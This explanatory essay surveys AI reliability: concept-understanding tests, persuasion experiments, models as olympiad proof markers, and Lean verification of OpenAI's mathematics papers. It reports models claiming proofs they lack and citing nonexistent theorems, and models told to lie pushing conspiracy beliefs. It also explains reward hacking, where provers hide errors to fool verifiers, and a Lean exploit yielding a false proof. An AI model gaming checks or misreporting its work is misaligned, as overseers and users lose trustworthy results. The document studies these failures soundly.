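It is less clear whether the errors show a distinctly non-human kind of misunderstanding, since plenty of students can recite a definition they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge that teachers might want to see a student use the quadratic formula several times before deciding that the student understands it. They therefore also required models to classify some examples correctly, and found that this only modestly raised the chance of getting ten further questions right. But ten in a row is a strict standard, and a model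 that was right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would meet it only 35% of the time.

They also considered whether the tasks were too hard, and replied with examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make. A comparison with people who took the same test would have been more convincing. Some of the labels counted as correct may also be debatable, since the psychology examples were Reddit posts that behavioural scientists judged for signs of bias.

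### Models that reject their own examples

A further experiment tested whether the models had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept, or no consistent idea at all. Each model tried to write either an example or a non-example of a concept, then classified its own text in a separate conversation. In 32% of cases, GPT-4o's classification didn't match what it had tried to write, compared with under 2% for o3-mini.

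Another test started from questions in a standard benchmark. When a model answered one correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its answers. It also wrote slightly wrong answers and graded those. In one case, a model correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, and answered that they were third cousins. When it graded this answer, it marked it wrong.

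The answer was right, because those two people share great-great-grandparents, and the model made its mistake while checking it. Mancoridis and colleagues count such cases too, reasoning that a grader who understood the concept would have accepted the answer. The test misses wrong answers that the model accepts, so they treat the result as a lower bound on misunderstanding.

On average, the grades were wrong about 31% of the time. The two tests rank the models very differently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were by far the least consistent about their own examples, yet they had two of the three lowest error rates when grading related questions. The o3-mini model was almost perfectly consistent on the first test but had a 33% error rate on the second. This makes it hard to treat either number as a measure of how well a model understands concepts in general. A user who needs to know whether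 a model can apply a definition is better off testing it on a few real cases.

### What readers make of a fluent answer

Readers usually see only the finished text, and its fluency gives little sign of these failures. Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* uses the word "epistemia" for the mistake of treating plausible language as a substitute for truth. The essay places the flaw in how people interpret models. Trout similarly warned about the feeling of having understood an explanation.

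Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong", as McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. In their explanation, people normally expect machines to lack intuition and judgment, but a personal, tailored conversation weakens this expectation. Tools for verifying the answer made users more sceptical.

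Scepticism helps readers tell true answers from false ones only if it falls mainly on the false ones. More direct evidence on this comes from an earlier experiment by Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), who showed 419 people genuine answers and answers with minor or major hallucinations, some with a warning that the text might be inaccurate. The warning lowered people's accuracy ratings for the hallucinated answers but not for the genuine ones. Presumably it led them to compare the text with what they already knew, which would help less on a topic they knew nothing about.

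### Arguments for a false claim

An explanation gives readers more to check than a bare verdict, so it could help them notice a mistake. It could also persuade them of something false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested how far models can push people toward or away from believing conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers had instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory, and had allowed it to lie.

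The models substantially lowered belief in a conspiracy theory when they argued against it and substantially raised belief when they argued for it. The researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard the case for the conspiracy also rated the model as more informative and more collaborative, and trusted AI more afterward.

These models were instructed to mislead people, so the experiments do not measure the harm from unintentional mistakes in ordinary answers. They do show that readers often fail to recognize a bad argument from its text alone. The study of political headlines by He, Horne and Nevo suggests the same.

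The truth did have some advantages. Arguments against the theories produced more of the very large changes in belief, and a later correction reversed the effect of the misleading conversations. Debunking conversations also much improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while conversations promoting a theory had little effect on them. People may be more careful about what they repeat than about what they come to suspect.

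Telling the models to use only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. Perhaps they had persuaded people mostly with false statements and had too little persuasive material without them. The instruction may also have made them argue less forcefully. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the theories. Both safeguards depend on whoever controls the model, and readers cannot tell from the argument which instructions the model received.

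## Marking olympiad proofs: can a model find the error in a written argument?

The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), one of the hardest American contests for school students, set six problems that each required a proof. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the problems to eleven reasoning models, which tried each one four times. Experts with experience in national olympiad teams or team selection marked each written solution out of 7, for a maximum total of 42.

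The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, and seven of the eleven models averaged 2.0 or less. Leading models already matched top human competitors in contests that ask only for a number, but those results were weak evidence that they could write a sound argument.

Flawed logic was the most common fault. Models took steps without justifying them, or called a crucial step "trivial" and did not prove it. Some checked a pattern in a few small cases and asserted that it always held, the same mistake as in the account of n² + n + 41. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was stuck, it often cited theorems that do not seem to exist. Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but these models almost always claimed to have solved it. In two attempts, however, OpenAI's o3 said that it could not give a rigorous solution.

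Models have improved a lot since then. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Benchmarks* that they retired their contest tests, including one on the 2026 USAMO, partly because models had become too good at them. According to the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) under a standard that gives a solution 0 if any essential step is unproved.

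Some models have also largely stopped claiming proofs they don't have. In one test they still run, Dekoninck and colleagues ask models to prove statements that recent papers have refuted. In the August 2026 edition, GPT-6 Astra claimed no proof in any of its 168 responses. It answered that the statement was false in 77 and that it could not prove the statement in the other 91. Other current models are less reliable. Gemini 4 Argon scored between 40% and 54% on three monthly editions, while a program that always answered that it could not prove the statement would have scored 67%.

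Experts cannot read every proof that models write, so researchers also use models to mark them. Early attempts went badly. When Petrov and colleagues gave o3-mini a marking scheme and a correct solution for each problem, it gave its own proofs 19.5 points out of 42, while the experts gave them 0.9. The newer o4-mini was usually closer to the experts, but it gave 12.8 points to another OpenAI model's proofs, which the experts had given 1.2.

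### Errors planted in correct proofs

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models as markers in a more controlled way. They started from correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems, chose a target mark and planted errors that should lower the score to that mark. The errors included logical gaps, misapplied theorems and calculation mistakes. Two people then independently marked the 48 resulting solutions.

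The models marked the proofs under two conditions. In the "blind" condition, they received only the problem and the solution to mark. In the "full" condition, they also received a correct reference solution and a scheme showing what each part of the proof was worth.

### A missing line in a proof about digits

The first USAMO problem shows how small a planted error can be. Given positive whole numbers k and d, contestants had to prove that there is a number N such that, for every odd n above N, all the digits of nᵏ in base 2n are greater than d. For example, if n = 7 and k = 2, then nᵏ is 49 and the base is 14. Since 49 = 3 × 14 + 7, the digits are 3 and 7.

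A correct solution takes N = 2^(k−1) × (d + 1). Number the digit positions from the right, starting at 0.

1. Since nᵏ is less than (2n)ᵏ, it has at most k digits, in positions 0 to k − 1.
2. The digit in position i is r/2^i, rounded down, where r is the remainder on dividing n^(k−i) by 2^(i+1) × n.
3. Both of those numbers are multiples of n, so r is too. It cannot be 0, because n^(k−i) is odd and 2^(i+1) × n is even. So r is at least n.
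4. The digit is therefore at least n/2^i, rounded down. Because n is greater than 2^(k−1) × (d + 1) and i is at most k − 1, the digit is greater than d.

In one flawed version, Ospanov and colleagues leave out step 1, so the proof loses one point out of 7. The remaining statements and the conclusion are all true. A marker has to notice that the problem concerns all the digits, while the argument covers only the first k from the right. Extending steps 2 to 4 to position k would not close the gap, because n^(k−k) is 1, which is not a multiple of n.

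A more serious error would be to shorten step 3 to "r is a multiple of n, so it is at least n". This overlooks 0, which is also a multiple of n, even though the step sounds reasonable. A marker could catch the error by asking where the proof uses the fact that n is odd. The shortened argument would apply equally to even n, for which the claim is false because the square of n always ends in 0 in base 2n.

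### How closely models agree with experts

The main measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²/49

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of solutions that received mark i from one marker and j from the other. Eᵢⱼ is the share we would expect if the two sets of marks were unrelated. Because the difference is squared, a four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

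Suppose an expert gives four solutions 0, 0, 7 and 7. A model that gives them 0, 1, 7 and 5 has a kappa of 0.94. A model that gives all four a 7 has a kappa of 0, even though half of its marks are right.

The two human markers had a kappa of 0.76. The table shows results for some of the models, using the rounded average of 16 marks for each solution. "Bias" is the average number of points by which a model marked too high (+) or too low (−).

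| Model | Kappa, full | Bias, full | Kappa, blind | Bias, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (reasoning) | 0.69 | −0.67 | 0.42 | −1.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | +0.44 | 0.43 | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 0.65 | +0.23 | 0.52 | −0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | +0.98 | 0.48 | −0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.49 | +1.33 | 0.39 | +1.56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.43 | +1.50 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.31 | +1.92 | 0.43 | −0.92 |

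The best kappa in the full condition, 0.69, looks close to the human figure, but the gap is wider on simpler measures. The two people differed by 0.62 points on average and were within one point of each other on 85% of the solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash differed from the experts' mark by 1.25 points on average and was within one point on 69%. In the blind condition, no model had a kappa above 0.53.

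GPT-5-mini and Kimi K2.5 marked better without the marking scheme. Each line of a scheme describes part of a correct proof, and a flawed proof often uses the same words. With the scheme, Kimi gave full marks to a solution that the experts had marked 0, and did so in all 16 attempts. Without it, Kimi gave the same solution an average of 0.69, and in one representative response it listed six major faults.

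Stronger models also gave credit for later steps that depended on an earlier error. Gemini 3 Pro deducted points from one solution for starting with a wrong definition, but gave full credit for the steps built on that definition. Its most common mark for the solution, which was worth 0, was 6. A majority vote over 16 attempts did not help Gemini, because its attempts agreed with one another on most solutions.

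Ospanov and colleagues tried to correct this leniency by having the model write an argument for every mark from 0 to 7 and then judge the arguments. Gemini 3 Pro's kappa rose from 0.45 to 0.63, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's barely changed. Some of the gain may come from stricter marking. In one published case, the model rated the arguments for 5 and 7 equally convincing, and the program matched the expert only because it chose the lower mark.

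The test used only 48 solutions to six problems and did not include the strongest current models. Planted errors may also be harder to find than the errors models make on their own. Qwen3.5-27B had a kappa of only about 0.3 on these solutions, but 0.80 on ProofBench, a collection of proofs written by models. The mix of marks could explain part of that difference, since kappa tends to be higher when more solutions are clearly right or clearly worthless.

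### Smaller markers and different instructions

Often a marker only needs to judge whether a proof is right or wrong. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models on this task, using proofs that experts had marked. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, so a model that accepts every proof scores 50%.

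Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the smaller models were at most about 11 points behind. But they were less consistent. When asked for a verdict on the same proof three times, they gave the same answer all three times up to 25% less often than the leading models.

The prompt mattered more than the size of the model. Requiring strict step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3%, because the model then rejected many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a marker checking one step at a time can miss how a later part of the proof resolves an apparent problem.

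The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs. Sometimes a model repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it. Other times it supplied a missing argument and then marked the proof as if the writer had included it. One of the researchers' prompts uses this tendency by telling the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

Using a set of twelve prompts, GPT-OSS-120B found nearly all of 140 known errors. The strictest prompt alone found only 108, and strict prompts also rejected many correct proofs. The researchers therefore called the same model twelve times on each proof, with a mix of general and specialised instructions, and accepted the proof if at least eight calls judged it correct. This raised the smaller models' accuracy by up to 9.1% and their consistency by up to 15.9%.

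Combining different models can also offset their biases. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) takes a majority vote of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which tends to mark too low, Gemma-4-31B, which tends to mark too high, and a third model. This helps if the first two err in opposite directions on the same proof.

### Training a marker

Developers can also train a model to mark proofs. For *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) needed thousands of proofs labelled right or wrong. Having experts mark them all would have taken at least 1,200 hours, so the researchers had three models give a total of five verdicts on each proof and kept only the proofs on which all five verdicts agreed. People then checked samples from each source of proofs, and the researchers discarded sources where people and models disagreed too often. On the remaining sources,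 people agreed with 94.3% of the labels.

Training on the final set of 20,904 labelled proofs raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 72.5% to 82.4% on 238 separate proofs that people had labelled. Always answering "correct" would have scored 59%. But the method can preserve a mistake that all the labelling models share, and it leaves out the proofs on which they disagreed, which are probably the hardest to mark.

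Another difficulty was that the reward depended only on the final verdict. A model that guesses is right about half the time, so training sometimes rewarded repetitive or garbled reasoning that happened to end in the right verdict. Once this began, the model could deteriorate badly within five to ten training steps. Yang and colleagues added another model to withhold the reward from such responses. This added model did not check the mathematics, so a fluent but mistaken criticism could still earn the reward if its verdict was right.

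For DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues tried to fix that too. Experts scored proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier earned

reward = 1 − |its score − the experts' score|

If a proof deserved 0.5, the verifier earned the full reward for answering 0.5, even if the flaw it described did not exist. To fix this, the researchers trained a second model, a "meta-verifier", to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score, and multiplied the reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before.

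### Selecting and repairing proofs

A trained verifier can help a model produce better proofs as well as mark finished ones. For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 worked as follows.

1. It wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times.
2. It took the 64 highest-scoring proofs and paired each with eight of the checks, preferring those that reported a fault.
3. For each pair, it wrote a revised proof that tried to fix the reported fault, and added it to the pool.
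4. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 checks.

Experts judged that the resulting proofs solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. They gave the model's answers to the 2024 Putnam, an American university contest, 118 points out of 120. Repeated checking evidently helped find good proofs in a large pool.

In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a similar system based on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra at the 2026 IMO. Official markers gave it 30 out of 42, one point more than it needed for a gold medal. During the search, the system accepted a proof only if two differently trained versions of the model gave it full marks in all 16 of their judgments.

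In an audit of 300 proofs on practice problems, this strict rule accepted 1.1% of the wrong proofs but rejected 81.3% of the right ones. Requiring only 14 of the 16 judgments would have recovered some right proofs, but it would also have accepted 17% of the wrong ones. The strict rule would be a poor way to mark a student's exam, but it makes sense for a search, because the system can keep working on a right proof it has rejected, while accepting a wrong one ends the search.

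Two of the 25 proofs the rule accepted were not fully correct, according to a separate jury of three leading models. One had a minor formal fault. The other deserved 0, since it relied on an invalid symmetry argument and a counterexample showed that its answer was wrong. The two versions had approved it 16 times out of 16, and a third version approved it another eight times. Their errors were evidently correlated, so more votes from the same models would probably not have exposed the mistake.

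### Writing for the marker

A prover trained on a verifier's scores learns to write whatever scores well. It can raise its score by fixing an error, but it may also do so by hiding the error in a long calculation or describing a doubtful step more confidently. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without doing the task the score is meant to measure.

This can also happen without further training, when a model keeps revising a proof in response to a marker's comments until there are none left. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) recommends treating a gap between automatic and human marks as a possible sign of it. The paper's automatic marks correlated strongly with human ones (0.93), but they could be less accurate on proofs written by AI.

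Shao and colleagues tried to keep the verifier ahead of the prover by retraining the verifier on new proofs that were hard to check. In the last two rounds, models labelled all of these proofs. Spot checks found that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments. The experts' marks on the final contest proofs are stronger evidence that the prover had learned more than how to score well with its verifier.

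For the 2026 IMO, the Nemotron system's own verifier put the system's total at about 32, two points above the official result. A separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 also gave it about 32. If the proofs had exploited a quirk of the system's own verifier, the jury should have given a lower total. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that the models share a blind spot. The models may instead have lacked information about how the official scheme awarded partial credit, since the whole difference came from two unsolved problems that earned one point each.

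### What a passing mark establishes

When a model passes a proof, that particular model found no serious fault under the instructions it was given. How strongly this supports the proof depends partly on where the proof came from. Suppose a model accepts 20% of correct proofs and 1% of incorrect ones. If half the proofs it receives are correct, about 95% of those it accepts will be correct. If only one in a hundred is correct, as might happen when a system makes many attempts at a problem beyond its ability, the figure falls to about 17%.

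An expert can also pass a flawed proof, but on these results an expert's pass is better evidence than a model's, especially when the expert did not help to train the prover. An independent check can give stronger evidence, such as trying small cases of the theorem or having a program check a formal proof.

A low mark on a proof is not evidence that the theorem is false. The proof about digits had a true conclusion and lost a point only because it left out a line.

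## OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers: what a proof checked by Lean establishes

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers that one of its unreleased models had written. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the papers reported progress on 372 of them, in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI estimated that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. It warned in its notes that results without a formal proof might contain errors, as Chen reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026).

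The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three came with code for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the Xena blog, writes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that around 45% of the 722 papers, or about 325, came with some Lean code. He also refers to 290 theorems with Lean code. He doesn't explain the difference, but two papers can share a theorem and its code, since the papers cover only 372 problems. On either count, more than half the papers, roughly 400, had no Lean code. Three of those were withdrawn, but that doesn't give an error rate, because anyone checking them had had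 only a day.

Buzzard thinks the Lean code for the rest is an important signal, but only after some tests, which nobody had yet done for many of these papers. He thinks people are too quick to conclude either that a paper with Lean code must be correct, or that a Lean check means little because Lean has had bugs and AI systems look for ways to cheat.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant, which is software for writing and checking formal proofs. Here is a complete Lean proof that the formula n² + n + 41, from the first section, does not always give a prime.

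```
import Mathlib

theorem not_always_prime :
    ¬ ∀ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41) := by
  intro h
  have h40 := h 40
  norm_num at h40
```

The first line loads Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. The theorem's statement comes between its name and the symbol `:=`. It means "it is not the case (¬) that for every (∀) natural number n, the value n² + n + 41 is prime". Everything after `:=` is the proof.

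1. `intro h` assumes that the formula always gives a prime and names this assumption h.
2. `have h40 := h 40` applies the assumption to n = 40, which gives the claim that 40² + 40 + 41 is prime.
3. `norm_num at h40` does the arithmetic, gets 1681, finds that 41 divides it and reduces the claim to "False". The assumption has led to a contradiction, so the proof is finished.

Lean checks this by checking types. In ordinary programming, a type check stops a function that takes a number from receiving a word. Lean treats each statement as a type, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. The assumption h is a function that takes a number n and returns a proof that the formula's value at n is prime. A proof is valid if each part has the type the next part requires.

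Commands such as `norm_num` are programs that work out the details of a proof. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, then checks the resulting proof. If a bug made `norm_num` produce a faulty proof that 43 divides 1681, the kernel should reject it. If we replace 40 with 39 in the code above, Lean reports an error, because the value at 39 is 1601, which is prime.

It therefore doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, or how many failed attempts came first. The kernel accepts a proof only if every step is there, whereas the models that marked olympiad proofs sometimes supplied a missing step and gave the writer credit for it.

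Writing such proofs by hand is slow, so few mathematicians did it for their own research. Language models changed this during 2026. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes how he and a colleague began using models to translate their papers into Lean in February and finished two within a month. More than a dozen mathematicians in his field have since done the same. Taylor uses the method to check theorems quickly, and to make sure the early parts of a long paper are correct before building on them.

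### Is it the right theorem?

Researchers call this kind of translation by AI autoformalization. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* divides it into two tasks, translating the statement of a theorem and producing a formal proof of it. The kernel checks only the proof, so if a model mistranslates the statement and then proves the wrong theorem, Lean will still accept the proof.

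Buzzard therefore first asks whether the statement in any Lean code matches the one in the paper. His example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. He gives a short piece of Lean code that seems to state the theorem and that reads, in words, "whatever natural numbers we choose for a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ".

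The code compiles, which means that Lean reports no error. But the statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. To be true, it would need the further condition that a, b and c are all greater than 0.

This mistake would soon be noticed, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. Suppose a model excluded 0 but required n to be a multiple of 4. The statement would then be true, and a model could prove it with an argument that goes back to Fermat. Lean would accept the proof even though the theorem, named "FermatsLastTheorem", left out most of the exponents.

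Some of OpenAI's Lean code proves less than the paper it accompanies. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is instead Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in itself. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every paper's main theorem. It had only supplied some code with each paper, and Buzzard got the impression that it published before some of the translations were complete.

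Reading a Lean statement is much easier than writing a Lean proof. Taylor estimates that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check with confidence that his papers' theorems had been translated correctly into Lean. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor describe a game they used for practice. A language model produced two Lean versions of a theorem, one with a subtle error, and the players had to find the error.

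The difficulty grows when a statement uses concepts that Mathlib doesn't define. Buzzard mentions a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, whose statement alone relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of Axiom's theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, including those of most of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked these definitions carefully.

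He thinks the best evidence that this statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That reasoning works for some errors. If a faulty definition had left one of the exceptional groups off the list, the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist. But if the definition had mistakenly added a group, the theorem would be slightly weaker and the proof would still be valid.

Using models to check statements has gone badly at least once. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a Meta project from the spring of 2026. Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations, but it had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Meta had reported success on 56% of the target statements in one book, and a Lean user who went through them could not find one without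 a fatal error. Another found that the project's algebraic geometry consisted of results already in Mathlib.

### Does it compile, and what does it assume?

Buzzard's second question is whether the code compiles. Somebody other than its author should test this, and the test can require a powerful computer. His machine ran out of memory on Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He also runs AI-written code in isolation from the rest of his computer, because the code could in theory delete his files.

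A Lean file can compile without proving its theorem, because Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, for unwritten proofs. Liehr and colleagues explain that Lean accepts a theorem whose whole proof is the word `sorry` and only issues a warning.

A proof may also depend on an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, beyond the three standard ones that most of Mathlib uses. The first standard axiom makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets a mathematician treat equivalent objects as equal, as we do with 1/2 and 2/4. The third lets a mathematician pick an element from any nonempty collection without giving a rule for choosing it. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms that a theorem depends on.

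*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, shows what this command can catch. The company found that Lean had two conflicting ways to extract part of a string of text. If the starting position was extremely large, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string, while its compiled code returned the whole original string. A proof could use both results to show that an empty string equals a non-empty one.

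A single contradiction can be used to prove anything. If 0 = 1, for example, multiplying both sides by any number x gives 0 = x, so all numbers are equal. Trail of Bits used its contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean displayed the same check marks it shows for a valid proof.

The kernel had worked correctly. The trick relied on `native_decide`, a command that accepts the result of compiled code as an axiom. `#print axioms` listed that axiom next to the three standard ones, so a reader who ran the command would have seen that the proof also depended on the compiler. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the mismatch within five days.

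Buzzard has no reason to expect OpenAI's papers to fail tests like these, but someone still has to run them on each paper before its Lean code can support the claim in the paper's title.

### A correct theorem and the paper beside it

If the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, and Lean has accepted a complete proof from the standard axioms, then the theorem is proved. The argument in the written paper could still be wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues raise this question about the most prominent of OpenAI's results.

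The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether their solutions can "blow up", with the flow becoming infinitely fast at some point. In September 2026, a month before it released the 722 papers, OpenAI announced a proof that they can. According to the company's account, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, AI agents reached the result after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it.

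Bastounis and colleagues argue that Lean checked a different proof from the one in the paper, so the check gives no evidence about whether the paper's proof is correct. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong.

They first use a polynomial to show how this can happen. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, but the proof they wrote for this wrongly factorises it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. They gave this proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted that proof, although the argument they had asked the model to translate was wrong.

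One of the two main examples in OpenAI's paper is Lemma 8.6. It concerns the equation Nφ = F, where F is a given function of two variables that repeats in both directions, N is a derivative in a fixed direction and φ is the unknown. As stated in the paper, the lemma limits the size of the derivatives of φ up to order m, using derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires derivatives of F up to order m + 5. That makes it a weaker result, so Lean has not verified the lemma as written.

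The difference comes from how each proof adds up an infinite series. Both break F into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. If F has m + 4 derivatives under control, the waves shrink at least as fast as |k| to the power −(m + 4). Taking m derivatives of φ multiplies them by up to |k| to the power m, and solving the equation costs up to one more factor of |k|. The remaining exponent is

−(m + 4) + m + 1 = −3

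In two dimensions, such a series has a finite sum whenever the exponent is below −2, so the paper's count is sufficient. The Lean proof uses a series with exponent −4, which requires the extra derivative. The mismatch therefore does not indicate a mistake in the paper. The Lean proof requires more than necessary, but it still reaches the final theorem, so the weaker estimate is evidently good enough for that purpose.

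The other example is an inequality that helps to show that two solutions with the same starting conditions must be identical. It limits the contribution of pressure near the edge of a ball of radius R. In simplified notation, the two versions are

paper: (C/R) × [(B + 1)√B + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)]

Lean: C × [(√B + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)]

where C is a constant, B measures the difference between the two flows inside the ball, and A measures how steeply that difference varies. The last terms agree once the factor 1/R is multiplied through. But the Lean version also contains A. The paper has an inequality that limits B in terms of A, while removing A from the Lean version would take a limit in the other direction.

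The arguments behind the two inequalities also differ. The paper relies on a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof uses only a special case of that theorem that is easy to prove directly, and compensates for the weaker result with a second inequality involving A. This approach presumably suits a model that has to supply every detail itself.

Bastounis and colleagues attribute the mismatches to how autoformalization works. The model uses the paper as a guide and revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it. Lean accepts any valid proof of the theorem, and where the paper's argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by finding a different one. Translating the Lean proof back into English would not be enough to show that it matches the paper's, because someone would still have to check the translation against both the Lean code and the original paper.

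The same model can help with that comparison. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra which passage worried them, it found each of the two mismatches in a little over three minutes. The researchers then had to confirm the mismatches by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming.

### Can a program always translate faithfully?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of translation. They imagine a textbook with an infinite numbered list of polynomial equations, each containing a number n and several unknowns. The textbook's author picks one equation and defines N as the smallest n for which it has no solution in natural numbers, then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

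The algebra is elementary, but the remark makes sense only if N exists. The equation x + y − n = 0, for example, has the solution x = n, y = 0 for every n, so there is no smallest n without a solution, and N and r are undefined. A translation into Lean can still compile, because Lean's usual command for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. The code then treats N as 0 and r as 1, and Lean confirms the identity even though the textbook's definition gives N and r no values here.

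A faithful translator would have to notice this and refuse. The theorem is that if the equations have at least nine unknowns besides n, no program can decide for every equation on the list whether N exists.

The proof turns each computer program into an equation that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program eventually stops on input n. So N exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide in every case whether another program will stop. Deciding whether a program stops on every input is harder, because even a machine that could solve the halting problem could not always do it.

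Bastounis and colleagues get questions of any finite level of difficulty by adding more layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition of N. This is what they mean by calling faithful autoformalization "harder than any computational problem".

The theorem is less discouraging than that phrase suggests, because it rules out a translator that always gives an answer and is never wrong on any equation in an infinite list. It allows one that sometimes answers "I can't tell", just as a model can avoid inventing birthdays by abstaining. It also doesn't show that any particular paper is hard to translate. Authors who define a number as the smallest with some property normally prove that such a number exists, and a translator can include that proof. If the proof is missing, the translator can add the existence of N to the Lean statement as an assumption, where readers will see it.

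People who use Lean to check theorems also have an answer to the Navier–Stokes examples. Liehr and colleagues hold that Lean code written for a single paper serves only to verify the theorem, and that the mathematician must check that it is the intended theorem. On this view, a Lean proof that takes a different route still serves its purpose. Neither example concerns the statement of the main theorem.

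This seems a good answer for readers who only want to know whether the theorem is true, but others need more. A mathematician who borrows Lemma 8.6 for a problem where only m + 4 derivatives are available cannot rely on the Lean code and has to check the written proof. Someone reading to learn a method also needs the printed argument to be right. A student who learned the false factorisation of the polynomial would get the wrong value at x = 0, regardless of what Lean had accepted.

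A paper that comes with Lean code can therefore be partly verified. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, the main theorem is proved, but some lemmas were proved in Lean in a different form from the one in the paper. The paper's versions of those lemmas depend on its written arguments, which need the same scrutiny as those in any other paper.

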